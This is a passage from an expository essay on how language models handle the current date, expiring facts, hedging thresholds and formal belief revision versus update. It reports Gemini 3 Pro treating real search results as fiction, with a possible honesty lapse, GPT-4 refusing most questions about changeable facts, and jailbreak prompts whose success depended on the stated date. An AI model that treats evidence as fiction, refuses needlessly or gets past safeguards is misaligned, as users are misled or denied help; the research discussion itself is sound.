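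The problem persisted into February 2026, and by then even search didn't always fix it. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* gives several examples from Gemini 3 Pro. When asked who led the American Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had described the search results as "alternate reality or satire". When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered whether the user wanted a forecast written as current news. The second mistake is riskier because a model that treats its answer as fiction may make up events.

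These cases are anecdotes, and Google's software summarises the reasoning before users see it. The answer about Hegseth was true, but if the summaries are accurate, the reasoning behind it treated the evidence as fictional, which raises a question about honesty. If the model regarded 2026 as hypothetical, it stated as fact something it didn't accept. Or it may have reasoned inconsistently, with no settled view about the year. That would fit the Stanford finding that a model can have more than one sense of the present, although those experiments didn't include Gemini. Blair suspects instead that heavy training on test scenarios may have made the model too ready to assume that any situation is a test.

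### How the date affects unrelated answers

Adding a date to the prompt also changes answers that have nothing to do with time. Zahran and colleagues gave six open models questions in mathematics, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following, and changed only the date in the system prompt. They configured the models so that repeating a run with the same date reproduced every answer. When they swapped one plausible date from 2024 to 2026 for another, a median of 6.6 per cent of questions switched between right and wrong across the combinations of model and test. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3 per cent.

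One question asked for the zeros of $x^2 + 1$ in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and $1 + 1 = 0$. Llama 3.2 3B found no zeros when the date was given as 10 February 2025, but correctly answered 1 when it was given as 12 February.

The effect probably has little to do with what the dates mean, because adjusting the batch size (how many questions the computer processes at once) changed about as many answers as moving the date by a day. Gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so total scores typically moved by only 2.3 percentage points, and no plausible date caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in any model. These side effects are therefore a poor reason to leave the date out.

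Changes in the date a model is given matter to researchers who want to reproduce a result. Zahran and colleagues checked 11 widely used software packages for evaluating models and found that none fixes the date by default. They also read 16 conference papers that used models whose templates insert the current date. None reported the date, although 13 named the type of graphics processor. Safety results can also depend on the date. The team tested 786 jailbreak prompts, which are messages designed to get around a model's safeguards, that had all worked on Llama 3.2 3B under one date. Under eight other plausible dates, between 15 and 32 per cent of them failed.

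Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date and reporting it with the results. That is enough for a mathematics test, but a test of how models hedge about officeholders should also repeat its questions under several dates, because the date determines how much time has passed since the training cutoff.

The researchers also searched for the most disruptive dates in any year, and the two Llama models behaved differently from the others. When the prompt gave the date as 25 February 1941, Llama 3.2 3B's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell by 18.8 points. Much of the loss came from refusals. Of 41 reviewed answers that implausible dates had turned from right to wrong, 25 were refusals. Most of these were generic, but six mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff. In another case, a response began with the claim that 1 July 1963 was not a valid date because it came before "the birth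 of the computer". The response went on to answer the question, but the commas in its opening claim broke an instruction not to use any.

Llama's template gives the model's cutoff, December 2023, just above the current date, so a date in 1941 contradicts the line before it. This contradiction explains part of the effect. When the researchers changed the stated cutoff to 1900, the loss on the knowledge test disappeared. But changing it to 3000, which leaves the contradiction in place, also removed more than half the loss. The other four models' templates also include a cutoff, but dates before the cutoff didn't cause similar refusals.

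Few users will send such dates by accident. The dates a faulty clock is most likely to produce, 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, did no more harm than randomly chosen dates. The harm can depend on the exact day as well as the year. Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.5 points lower than usual on the knowledge test when the date was 17 January 3846, but slightly higher than usual when it was 14 July 3846.

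## How quickly facts expire, and when to hedge

A model that knows 17 months have passed also needs some idea of how often prime ministers change to estimate the probability that A is still prime minister. It then needs a rule for deciding, from that probability, whether to answer flatly, hedge, search or abstain.

### The persistence assumption

AI researchers first encountered the persistence assumption as a problem for programs that reason in formal logic. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a program has one rule that painting an object changes its colour and another that moving it changes its position. The program paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes a colour change during the move. A programmer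 can add rules for what each action leaves unchanged, but $M$ actions and $N$ properties require almost $M \times N$ such rules. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969.

The usual remedy is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary, a default called the common sense law of inertia. People justify it by saying that most things stay the same, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor questioned that reason. He defined every particle in the universe as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so that switching off the fridge changes an astronomical number of facts. The example is deliberately artificial, but the choice of which properties to track also matters for ordinary facts. "A is prime minister" can stay true through a year in which the size of A's cabinet changes three times, so there is no single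 rate at which facts expire.

*A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* (McDermott, 1982) assigns different lifetimes to different facts. A boulder's location persists for decades, a sleeping cat's for minutes, and a waking cat's for seconds. When the lifetime runs out, the program no longer has grounds to infer where the cat is, but it doesn't conclude that the cat has moved.

McDermott also noticed a problem with giving the cat's location a new lifetime at every moment the cat is there. The program can infer that the cat will still be there just before the first lifetime ends, start a second lifetime from that inference, and eventually conclude that the cat will stay forever. He avoided this by starting the lifetime only from the observation itself. Similarly, a language model that repeats in November 2026 that A is prime minister adds no evidence, so the fact's lifetime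 still runs from June 2025.

### From lifetimes to probabilities

If a fact is given a fixed lifetime, confidence in it stays full until the last moment and then drops to zero. Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, replaced the fixed lifetime with a survivor function, which gives the probability that a fact still holds after any length of time. They describe a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train. He can be fairly sure that it won't be there on his next ride, without knowing who will take it or when. Likewise, a model can lower its confidence that an official is still in office without predicting the successor's appointment.

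The simplest survivor function assumes a constant *hazard rate* $h$, the chance per unit of time that a fact which still holds stops holding. Divide the gap $g$ into $n$ short steps. The fact survives each step with a probability of about $1 - hg/n$, so the probability that it survives all of them is

$$\left(1 - \frac{hg}{n}\right)^n \longrightarrow e^{-hg} \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

If the office of prime minister changes hands 0.25 times a year, or once every four years on average, the probability that A is still there after 17 months is

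$$e^{-0.25 \times 17/12} \approx 0.70.$$

Other facts need very different rates. Vu and colleagues' classes of never-changing, slow-changing and fast-changing questions amount to rough hazard rates of zero, a fraction of one per year, and one or more per year. The rates below are assumptions for illustration:

| Fact | Changes per year | Still true after 2 months | Still true after 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
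| Capital city | 0.002 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Prime minister | 0.25 | 96% | 70% |
| Latest winner of an annual prize | 1 | 85% | 24% |
| Share price to the cent | many thousands | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The precision of a claim also affects how long it stays true. "The shares cost 55.51 dollars" may expire within seconds, but "the shares cost between 40 and 70 dollars" could stay true for a year. A model can therefore sometimes avoid hedging by giving a less precise answer.

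The gap may be an estimate. If it could be anything from 8 to 26 months, as in the earlier calculation for a model without a clock, averaging over that range gives 0.71, almost the same result. Ignoring the gap is much worse than estimating it roughly. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* found that chat models tend to place the present within a year of the end of their later training data, so a model that relied on its own estimate of the date would usually hedge too little.

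### Where a constant rate fails

The table's figure of 24 per cent for the annual prize is wrong. After 17 months the jury has certainly chosen a new winner, so the chance that the old answer still holds is close to zero. The figure is based on a constant rate of change, which spreads the risk evenly over the year, but many real changes come on known dates.

Elections have the same effect on prime ministers. If one fell within the gap and incumbents win half the time, multiplying 0.70 by 0.5 gives 0.35, but this is right only if the rate of 0.25 excludes election defeats. Dean and Kanazawa warn that combining a general rate of decay with a specific event tends to count the same effects twice. Suppose elections come every four years and incumbents lose half of them. Election defeats then account for 0.125 changes a year, and resignations, deaths and party revolts account for the other 0.125.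 A has an 84 per cent chance of surviving a gap without an election and a 42 per cent chance of surviving a gap with one. The constant rate gives 70 per cent, which is too low for the first case and too high for the second.

Dean and Kanazawa suggest a way to discover such events from data. Their program runs a factory's loading dock and records how long truck drivers wait. An announcement that the factory closes in 15 minutes will make some drivers leave, while free coffee and doughnuts will persuade others to stay. An abrupt drop in the measured curve of waiting times is a sign that the program's theory is missing an event.

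The rate can also depend on how long a fact has already held. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to values in Wikipedia articles and simulated patient records:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\tau)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $\tau$ sets the typical lifetime, and $\kappa$ determines whether the hazard rises or falls with age. The hazard is constant when $\kappa = 1$. Karhade found $\kappa$ below 1 for every group of Wikipedia facts and for nine of ten groups of medical facts, so the longer a value had lasted, the less likely it was to change soon. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, because courses of treatment come to an end.

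With $\tau$ at four years and $\kappa$ at 0.5, a prime minister appointed on the day of the cutoff has a 55 per cent chance of still being in office 17 months later, compared with 89 per cent for one who had already served eight years. Real politicians may not follow this pattern, and term limits reverse it. To use the curve, a model would need the date A took office, but Kim and colleagues found that models often get such dates wrong even when they name the right person.

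The hazard may also fall because a collection mixes different kinds of fact. Short-lived facts drop out early and durable ones remain, so the average rate falls even if each fact's own rate is constant. The simulated patient records are weaker evidence, since their patterns partly reflect how programmers wrote the simulator. For retrieval, Karhade found that applying one decay rate to every fact did 18 times worse than ignoring age. In a cancer patient's file, for example, a single rate would give less weight to a genetic mutation recorded in 2021, which is still present, than to a 2023 scan that later scans have contradicted.

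Elbadry and colleagues tested the constant-rate formula on officeholders, coaches, chairpersons and company owners. They gave each fact its own rate, based on how often it had changed before the model's cutoff, and scored its risk of having changed since as $1 - e^{-hg}$. On the 92 per cent of questions about facts with at least one earlier change, the formula separated changed from unchanged facts with a score of 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing. This was better than any method based on the model's confidence, but well below the 0.91 of their classifier trained on the model's internal activations. On the other 8 per cent, the formula did no better than guessing, because it gives a rate of zero to any fact that had not changed before the cutoff and so treats it as permanent.

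Borrowing information from similar facts avoids that mistake. If comparable offices change hands every four years, one can add an imaginary change and four imaginary years to each record. An office with no change in ten years then gets a rate of

$$h = \frac{0 + 1}{10 + 4} \approx 0.07,$$

and its holder has a 90 per cent chance of lasting 17 months. Karhade's system does something similar on a larger scale. It starts a new subject with the rate typical of its kind and setting, then shifts towards the subject's own record as observations accumulate.

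### When to assert, hedge or search

A probability of 0.70 doesn't by itself settle what the model should say. That depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good of a right one. Suppose that a correct answer scores 1, an error costs $k$ and abstention scores 0. A model that is right with probability $p$ should assert the answer when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

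If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a correct answer gains, the confidence threshold is 0.75. Stating A without a hedge at 0.70 confidence has an expected score of −0.2, so the model should hedge or search instead.

Combining this rule with the survival formula gives the longest gap at which a flat answer is still worthwhile:

$$g^* = \frac{1}{h}\ln\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

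This is just under 14 months for the prime minister, so the model could name A without qualification until late August 2026. It is about 144 years for the capital city.

The rule so far doesn't allow for hedging. Suppose a hedged answer scores 0.8 when it is right, since the user may spend time checking it, and loses only 1 when it is wrong, since checking may catch the error. With $k$ still at 3, hedging beats abstaining when $p$ is above 0.56, and a flat answer beats hedging only when $p$ is above 0.91, up from the threshold of 0.75 without hedging. When $p$ is 0.70, the best reply is "probably still A". When $p$ is 0.42, after an election, the model should make no claim about who holds office now, but it can still give the dated claim about June 2025.

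Searching adds a cost $c$ for delay and computing. If the search always finds the right answer, it scores $1 - c$, and it beats a flat assertion when

$$c < (1+k)(1-p).$$

For the capital city, the right-hand side is about 0.01, so a search is worthwhile only if it is almost free. For the prime minister, searching beats the hedge as long as it costs less than 0.74. Real searches sometimes return old or mistaken pages. If the search is right 95 per cent of the time and the model simply repeats the result, it scores $0.80 - c$. That is still a good choice for the prime minister at a low cost, but for the capital city it is worse than answering from memory even when the search is free. (The rule can also fail during breaking news, when a fact that rarely changes has just done so.)

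Higher stakes should change what the model does with its estimate, but not the estimate itself. A user's need for the name in a legal document may justify a $k$ of 9, which raises the basic threshold to 0.9. But A's chance of being in office is still 70 per cent, and a model that reported 40 per cent to make the user careful would misrepresent its evidence.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models set $k$ at zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. With no penalty for errors, the threshold for answering is also zero, so naming A raises the expected score even when A has a 1 per cent chance of being in office. If two models know the same things but only one guesses when unsure, that one gets the higher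 score. Adding search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target $t$ to each question, with instructions to answer only if the model is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. This is the rule above with the penalty calculated from the threshold, so a target of 0.75 means a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) Some national exams have penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

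Stating the target lets a tester check whether a model adjusts its behaviour to it. For changeable facts, the tester could also vary the date. At the assumed rate of 0.25, a well-calibrated model would name A under targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 when its information is two months old. At 17 months it would name A only under the 0.5 target, and at 40 months, when A's chance has fallen to 43 per cent, it would not name A under any of them. A model that habitually guesses would name A every time, and one that habitually disclaims might never name it.

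Kalai and colleagues admit that "correct", "incorrect" and "don't know" are too few categories, since people also hedge, leave out details and ask questions. Their remedy also applies only to formal tests. Developers train chat models partly on people's preferences between replies. According to earlier research cited in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training on those preferences can teach a model to sound sure even if every test penalises guessing.

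### Predicting how long facts last

These rules need an estimate of how quickly each fact changes, and for most facts nobody has compiled a history. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, tried to predict how long a fact stays true from its wording alone. They trained a small language model to complete statements with a length of time, such as "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens, lasting" with "4 years". Most of its useful training examples came from dated facts in Wikidata. On questions people had typed into a search engine, the model came within three years of the true duration for 65 per cent of facts, compared with 11 per cent for a method that always predicted the average.

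They then used the predictions to lower the confidence of two question-answering systems built on information from 2018 but tested on the answers of 2021. If $c$ is a system's original confidence and $D$ the predicted duration, the adjusted confidence is

$$c' = c \times P(D \geq g).$$

The test had 322 questions, and the answers to 157 of them had changed over the three years. That works out at a hazard rate of about 0.22 a year, close to the rate in the prime minister example. (It isn't typical of search questions in general. From the drift that Jiang and colleagues measured over six years in the test set these questions came from, one gets about 0.05.) The table gives each system's calibration error, the average difference between its confidence and its accuracy:

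| Adjustment | T5, answering from memory | DPR, using Wikipedia from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Reduction based on predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Zero confidence in answers known to have changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

The duration estimates cut the error by about half, but much of that gain came from lowering confidence in every answer. For DPR, lowering confidence uniformly did nearly as well. The estimates also hardly improved the systems' ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. On that measure, where 0.5 is guessing, T5 stayed at 0.77 and DPR rose from 0.63 to 0.65.

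One weakness is that the method compares a fact's whole duration with the time since the cutoff and ignores when the fact began. If a games host keeps its title for four years and had held it for three at the cutoff, the fact is out of date two years after the cutoff, but the method would keep most of the model's confidence in it.

Zhang and Choi also used the predictions to decide when to search. The system searched a newer copy of Wikipedia when the predicted chance of a change was at least 50 per cent, and T5 answered from memory when it was lower. The system searched for 46 per cent of questions, and its overall accuracy was 20.5 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent without searching and 19.6 per cent when it always searched. The advantage over constant searching is only about three questions, so it is safer to conclude that selective searching did as well with less than half the lookups.

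Later work relies more on recorded histories or on the model's internal state. *HALO* (2025) estimates a fact's half-life, the time its validity takes to halve, from the intervals between past updates. At a constant rate $h$, the half-life is $\ln 2 / h$, or 2.8 years for the prime minister. *HALO* assumes all the facts it classes as active share one half-life, and Karhade's results are evidence against this kind of simplification.

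Elbadry and colleagues' classifier requires many dated examples for training, but once trained it doesn't need a fact's history. In their simulated searches, checking the 20 per cent of answers it rated riskiest raised accuracy to 76.5 per cent. Choosing answers by the model's uncertainty about its first word required checking 29 per cent to reach the same accuracy. The classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.78 on facts that seldom appear with dates in an open collection of training text. Models may need the most help with those facts. The models tested were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

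### Too much caution and too little

Zhang and Choi put the same 322 questions to GPT-4 in its early days, and it declined to answer 86 per cent of them. It declined 95 per cent of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021 and 79 per cent of those whose answers hadn't. That means about 53 per cent of the questions it declined had changed answers, compared with 49 per cent of the whole set, so users could infer almost nothing from a refusal about whether the old answer had expired.

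Zhang and Choi conclude that GPT-4 abstained too often. The 79 per cent figure somewhat overstates the problem, because GPT-4's training data ended in 2021 and the researchers questioned it later. Some answers that had held from 2018 to 2021 could have changed by then. GPT-4 had no way to rule this out, so it had reason to hedge its answers rather than refuse to give them.

Developers probably hear more complaints about needless caution than about false confidence. Users can see an unnecessary warning, but a user who gets an outdated name without a warning may never find out, or may find out only after writing to the wrong minister. Relying on complaint counts would therefore push a model towards asserting too much, as raters' preference for confident answers also does.

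A hedge can also fail because of how people read it. Suppose a user checks any answer they think is less than 75 per cent likely to be true. The model gives A a 70 per cent chance and replies "probably still A". A user who takes "probably" to mean 60 per cent will check, but one who takes it to mean 90 per cent won't. Over 100 such answers, the second user will act on about 30 false ones while expecting 10.

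Stating the probability solves part of this problem. It can sound absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a speaker who is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday, but "about 70 per cent" is natural enough for an officeholder. Zhang and Choi favour showing users how long a fact is expected to last, because this explains why an answer may be unreliable. For A, the model could say, "My information is 17 months old, and this office changes hands about every four years."

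## Formal theories of belief change: revision and update

If a model believes that A is prime minister and accepts a user's report that B is, it has to give up at least one old belief. It might choose wrongly, by concluding that A never held the office or by continuing to describe A's cabinet as current. Logicians have studied such choices since the 1980s. Their theories distinguish *revision*, which is belief change on learning more about a world that has not changed, from *update*, which is belief change on learning that the world has changed.

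### The AGM theory of revision

The standard theory of revision, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying how legal codes change, a similar problem because a new law can conflict with old ones and somebody has to decide which of them to repeal. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, still describe AGM as the dominant approach.

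AGM represents a person's beliefs as a *belief set* $K$, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from its members. If $K$ includes "A is prime minister" and "there is only one prime minister at a time", it also includes "B is not prime minister". Nobody draws every consequence of what they believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi therefore treated the belief set as what people are committed to believing, whether or not they have worked it out. A language model can also miss consequences of what it has accepted, for example by accepting that B is prime minister and then naming A as the country's representative at a summit.

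The theory has three operations. *Expansion* adds a sentence $p$ and removes nothing. With $\mathrm{Cn}(X)$ for all the logical consequences of $X$,

$$K + p = \mathrm{Cn}(K \cup \{p\}).$$

*Contraction*, written $K \div p$, removes $p$ without adding its opposite. Someone who learns that a news report was satire might contract in this way and end up with no view about its subject. *Revision*, written $K * p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever would contradict it. The usual definition, the Levi identity, builds it from the other two:

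$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

To accept "B is prime minister", the model first stops believing that B is not prime minister. This means giving up either "A is prime minister" or the rule that there is only one prime minister at a time. The model then adds "B is prime minister" to its beliefs.

AGM doesn't prescribe a single way to revise. It sets out eight postulates that any rational revision should satisfy:

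| Postulate | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K * p = \mathrm{Cn}(K * p)$ | The new beliefs include all their own consequences. |
| Success | $p \in K * p$ | The believer accepts the news. |
| Inclusion | $K * p \subseteq K + p$ | Revision adds nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the news. |
| Vacuity | If $\neg p \notin K$, then $K * p = K + p$ | If the news fits the old beliefs, the believer keeps them all and adds it. |
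| Consistency | $K * p$ is consistent if $p$ is | News that doesn't contradict itself never leads to contradictory beliefs. |
| Extensionality | If $p \leftrightarrow q \in \mathrm{Cn}(\varnothing)$, then $K * p = K * q$ | Two logically equivalent wordings have the same effect. |
| Superexpansion | $K * (p \wedge q) \subseteq (K * p) + q$ | Learning $p$ and $q$ together supports nothing beyond learning $p$ and then adding $q$. |
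| Subexpansion | If $\neg q \notin K * p$, then $(K * p) + q \subseteq K * (p \wedge q)$ | It also supports nothing less, provided $q$ fits the beliefs that result from learning $p$. |

The AGM postulates allow a revision to discard too much. Suppose that a model, on hearing anything that contradicted its beliefs, kept only the news and its consequences. On learning that B is prime minister, it would forget the boiling point of water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this operation satisfies the postulates. A sensible revision therefore needs a further constraint, usually a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant the believer should be to lose them. Gärdenfors proposed that people should give up single facts before beliefs with more explanatory power, such as laws of nature. On that ranking, the model keeps the rule that there is one prime minister at a time and drops the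 belief that A holds the office.

### Katsuno and Mendelzon's objection

In 1991 the computer scientists Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that no single set of postulates suits every kind of belief change. Their paper, *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (also in Gärdenfors's 1992 collection), starts from databases, where an instruction such as "increase Joe's salary by 5%" records a change in his salary without implying that the old figure was an error. They concluded that the AGM postulates need drastic changes to describe this kind of change.

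For example, suppose you know that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If somebody tells you that there is a book on the table, you can conclude that there is no magazine. If they tell you instead that they have just put a book there, you can't conclude anything about the magazine, because it may have been there all along.

In both cases, you learn that a book is on the table, which is compatible with what you already knew. Vacuity therefore requires you to add this belief and keep all your others, including the belief that only one of the two items is there. This is correct in the first case but wrong in the second.

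Katsuno and Mendelzon's alternative is easiest to explain with *possible worlds*, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. Before the news, two worlds fit your beliefs, one with only the book on the table and one with only the magazine. Revision treats them as competing descriptions of the same situation, so the news rules out the magazine world. Update instead changes each world just enough to make the news true. The book world needs no change, and the magazine world gains a book, so it now has both items on the table. Update keeps both results, so you still don't know whether the magazine is on the table.

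Let $[K]$ be the worlds that fit the beliefs in $K$, and $[p]$ the worlds in which $p$ is true. The two operations are then

$$[K * p] = \min_{\le_K}\,[p], \qquad [K \diamond p] = \bigcup_{w \in [K]} \min_{\le_w}\,[p],$$

where $\min$ picks out the closest worlds. Revision, on the left, measures closeness to the belief set as a whole. Update, written with a diamond, measures closeness to each world $w$ separately and pools the results.

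Many of the postulates are the same. Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, rewrites both lists in a single notation. If a person's beliefs are consistent to begin with, six of AGM's eight postulates also hold for update. The exceptions are Vacuity and Subexpansion. Update replaces Vacuity with a weaker rule:

$$\text{If } p \in K, \text{ then } K \diamond p = K.$$

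In update, news you already believe leaves your beliefs unchanged, but news that is only consistent with them can still lead you to drop some, as in the book example. Subexpansion holds only in a stricter version of update, and only when your beliefs settle every question.

Update also has a rule of its own, the disjunction rule. If you know that one of two accounts, $K_1$ or $K_2$, is true, you can update each of them and combine the results:

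$$(K_1 \vee K_2) \diamond p \equiv (K_1 \diamond p) \vee (K_2 \diamond p)$$

As a side effect, update can't repair contradictory beliefs. Such beliefs fit no possible world, so update has nothing to change, whereas AGM's Consistency postulate lets revision start again from the new information. This could matter for a model that has learned from some texts that Z is prime minister and from others that A is.

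### Was the model wrong about A?

Suppose that the model believes A is prime minister and then learns that B is. Under both revision and update, it would drop the belief that A is prime minister and accept that B is, but it would draw different conclusions about the past. Revision treats the old belief and the news as descriptions of the same situation, so the model would conclude that it was wrong about A. Under update, it would conclude that A was prime minister and B now is.

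If the model's memory of June 2025 is sound, only the second reply is honest. A reply such as "You're right, I was mistaken about A" does not distinguish between two claims. If the model had flatly stated that A is prime minister, it should withdraw that, because it was a claim about November 2026. It has no reason to withdraw the claim about June 2025, and doing so would mislead anyone writing a history of that year. The choice also affects other beliefs, because being wrong about A would give the model some reason to doubt whatever else it learned from the texts that named A, while a change of government would not.

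It isn't always clear from new information whether revision or update is appropriate. *Unified Semantics for Revision and Update or the Theory of Lazy Update* (Becher, 1995) gives the example of someone moving to a new office who has heard that there are ants in it if and only if there have been ants before. On the first day, an ant appears. The person would conclude by revision that there have been ants all along, but update allows that they arrived only recently, perhaps for the leftovers of yesterday's party. The right conclusion depends on how likely it is that something changed.

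The way the news arrives can help distinguish revision from update. Bonanno imagines two closed rooms with lights that are either both on or both off. If nobody has entered and a camera shows that the light in room B is on, the light in room A must be on too. If you see a robot enter room B and set off the motion-activated switch there, you learn nothing about room A. Similarly, "B became prime minister in March 2026" describes an event after the cutoff, so it calls for an update. "B is prime minister" could mean either that the office changed hands after the cutoff or that the model's belief was already wrong, so the model could reasonably ask when B took office.

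The event also determines what else has changed. Boutilier's *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update* treats update as finding the most plausible event that would make the news true, then predicting what else that event would cause. In his example, an employee named Fred works in either Purchasing or Finance, and his salary has risen from $40,000 to $50,000. A raise of that size usually comes with a promotion in Finance and without one in Purchasing. The updated beliefs are therefore that Fred has moved up a level if he is in Finance and kept his rank if he is in Purchasing.

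How B replaced A as prime minister affects what else is likely to have changed. If B won an election for another party, most of A's ministers have probably gone as well. If B took over as leader of A's own party, the finance minister may still be in place. A model that replaces one name with another, without considering how the change came about, will give outdated answers about the rest of the government.

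### Giving every belief a date

Much of this difficulty comes from sentences that don't say what time they are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Katsuno and Mendelzon with a remedy, which is to make each belief a pair $\langle p, t \rangle$, meaning that $p$ holds at time $t$. Suppose you know that exactly one item was on the table at $t_1$, and let $t_2$ be a later time. If you learn that the book was already there at $t_1$, you add $\langle \text{book}, t_1 \rangle$ and can infer that the magazine wasn't there at $t_1$. If you learn instead that somebody put the book there at $t_2$, you add $\langle \text{book}, t_2 \rangle$, which implies nothing about the magazine.

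Now take the prime minister, with $c$ for the cutoff and $n$ for the present. The model starts with three beliefs:

$$A_c, \qquad A_c \rightarrow A_n, \qquad B_n \rightarrow \neg A_n$$

The first is its memory that A was in office at the cutoff, the second is the persistence assumption, and the third is that A and B can't both be in office now. The first two imply that A is in office now. The news, $B_n$, contradicts this conclusion but not the memory. To become consistent again, the model has to give up something, and the natural choice is the persistence assumption, which was only a default, while keeping the memory of A in June 2025.

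This works best if the model treats "A is prime minister now" as a conclusion rather than an independent belief. Logicians make the same distinction with a *belief base*, which contains only the beliefs a person holds independently. The person's other beliefs follow from these. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob no longer does.

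Suppose a model learns only that the government fell in early 2026, and therefore gives up the persistence assumption. If it had inferred from that assumption that A is in office now, that conclusion loses its support and is dropped too. If it holds "A is prime minister" as a separate belief, like Abe's belief about Ms Smith, nothing in the logic removes the belief, and the model may go on naming A. Ordinary training probably leads models to hold such facts as separate beliefs, because so little of the text is dated.

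### Does dating remove the distinction?

The distinction between revision and update is less clear if every belief has a date. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, argue that revision requires sentences whose truth doesn't change, such as "At time 0 the block is on the table", but doesn't require an unchanging world. The truth of "The block is on the table" can change because the sentence implicitly refers to the present.

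Friedman and Halpern tested the idea by taking a system that performs Katsuno and Mendelzon's update and replacing each sentence $p$ with a family of dated sentences, "$p$ is true at time $m$". The new system describes exactly the same events but behaves almost like AGM revision, with two differences. AGM needs a ranking in which any two possibilities are comparable, while update allows some to be incomparable. AGM also assumes that a person could observe anything they can express, but nobody can observe on Monday what is true on Tuesday. They consider neither difference serious, since some variants of AGM drop the complete ranking and the missing observations are easy to add.

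Becher connected revision and update by starting from update. Her "lazy update" first works out how each possible world would have to change, then keeps only the results that needed the smallest change overall. In the book and magazine example, the book world needs no change, so lazy update discards the result that started from the magazine world. Lazy update satisfies all eight AGM postulates for revision.

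Bonanno goes further and argues that the contrast between a static and a changing world is only an interpretation of the postulates, since none of them refers to time. In his version of the theory, revision meets every requirement for update plus two stricter ones. The two treatments of the lights differ only in which world counts as closest to the one where both lights are off. For revision, the closest world has both lights on, while for update it has only room B's light on. He suggests that a better theory should include dates in its language.

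Dating beliefs removes the need for two separate operations, but the model must still choose which dated belief to give up. The news about B is consistent with A having left office after June 2025, but also with the model having been wrong about June 2025. A model that always gives up the persistence assumption is still treating all news as update, and one that always gives up the memory is treating all news as revision.

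### Where the theories fall short

AGM's Success postulate requires the believer to accept whatever they hear. A chat model that followed it would believe anything a user said, such as that a footballer had been made king. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success the most controversial of the basic postulates and describes several *non-prioritised* theories, which don't automatically give new information priority over old beliefs.

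In semi-revision, the believer accepts news only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. Makinson's screened revision protects a core of beliefs and rejects any news that conflicts with them. This is risky if the core contains a fact that can expire. Gemini 3 behaved in November 2025 as if "it is 2024" belonged to such a core, at least until it could search. Credibility-limited revision fixes in advance a set $C$ of sentences that the believer is willing to accept:

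$$K \mathbin{?} p = \begin{cases} K * p & \text{if } p \in C \\ K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Selective revision lets the believer accept part of a message. If a user writes that B won a landslide and is now prime minister, the model could accept the appointment and stay neutral about the landslide. All of these methods improve on believing everything, but they still sort claims into accepted and rejected, so they can't express the view that a report is probably true.

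Another problem is specific to update, which can't correct a mistaken belief about the past. In Friedman and Halpern's example, a woman parks her car with a full tank and goes indoors. When she comes out, the car is where she left it, but a little later she notices that the tank is no longer full. She might suspect that her husband, who also has keys, took the car out while she was inside. But update, at least in the form that Friedman and Halpern give it, places abnormal events as late as possible, so she would conclude that the fuel disappeared, for no known reason, after she came back out.

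A language model could go wrong in the same way. In the earlier case, a model still believes Z is in office, although A took over in January 2025. If a user tells it that A is prime minister and it applies update, it will conclude that A took office after the cutoff. The model now has the right name, but it may wrongly tell the user that the change happened too recently for it to know about. Friedman and Halpern prove that update keeps beliefs correct if they are correct to begin with and the news gives enough information about the change, but this guarantee doesn't cover a model that starts out wrong.

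Irreversible changes cause a related problem, because update allows any state of the world to follow any other. Someone who thinks Mr Bond may be dead and then sees him alive should conclude that he never died. Under the disjunction rule, they would also have to work out how he came back to life. Similarly, a genuine new interview with a retired politician is evidence that reports of their death before the cutoff were false.

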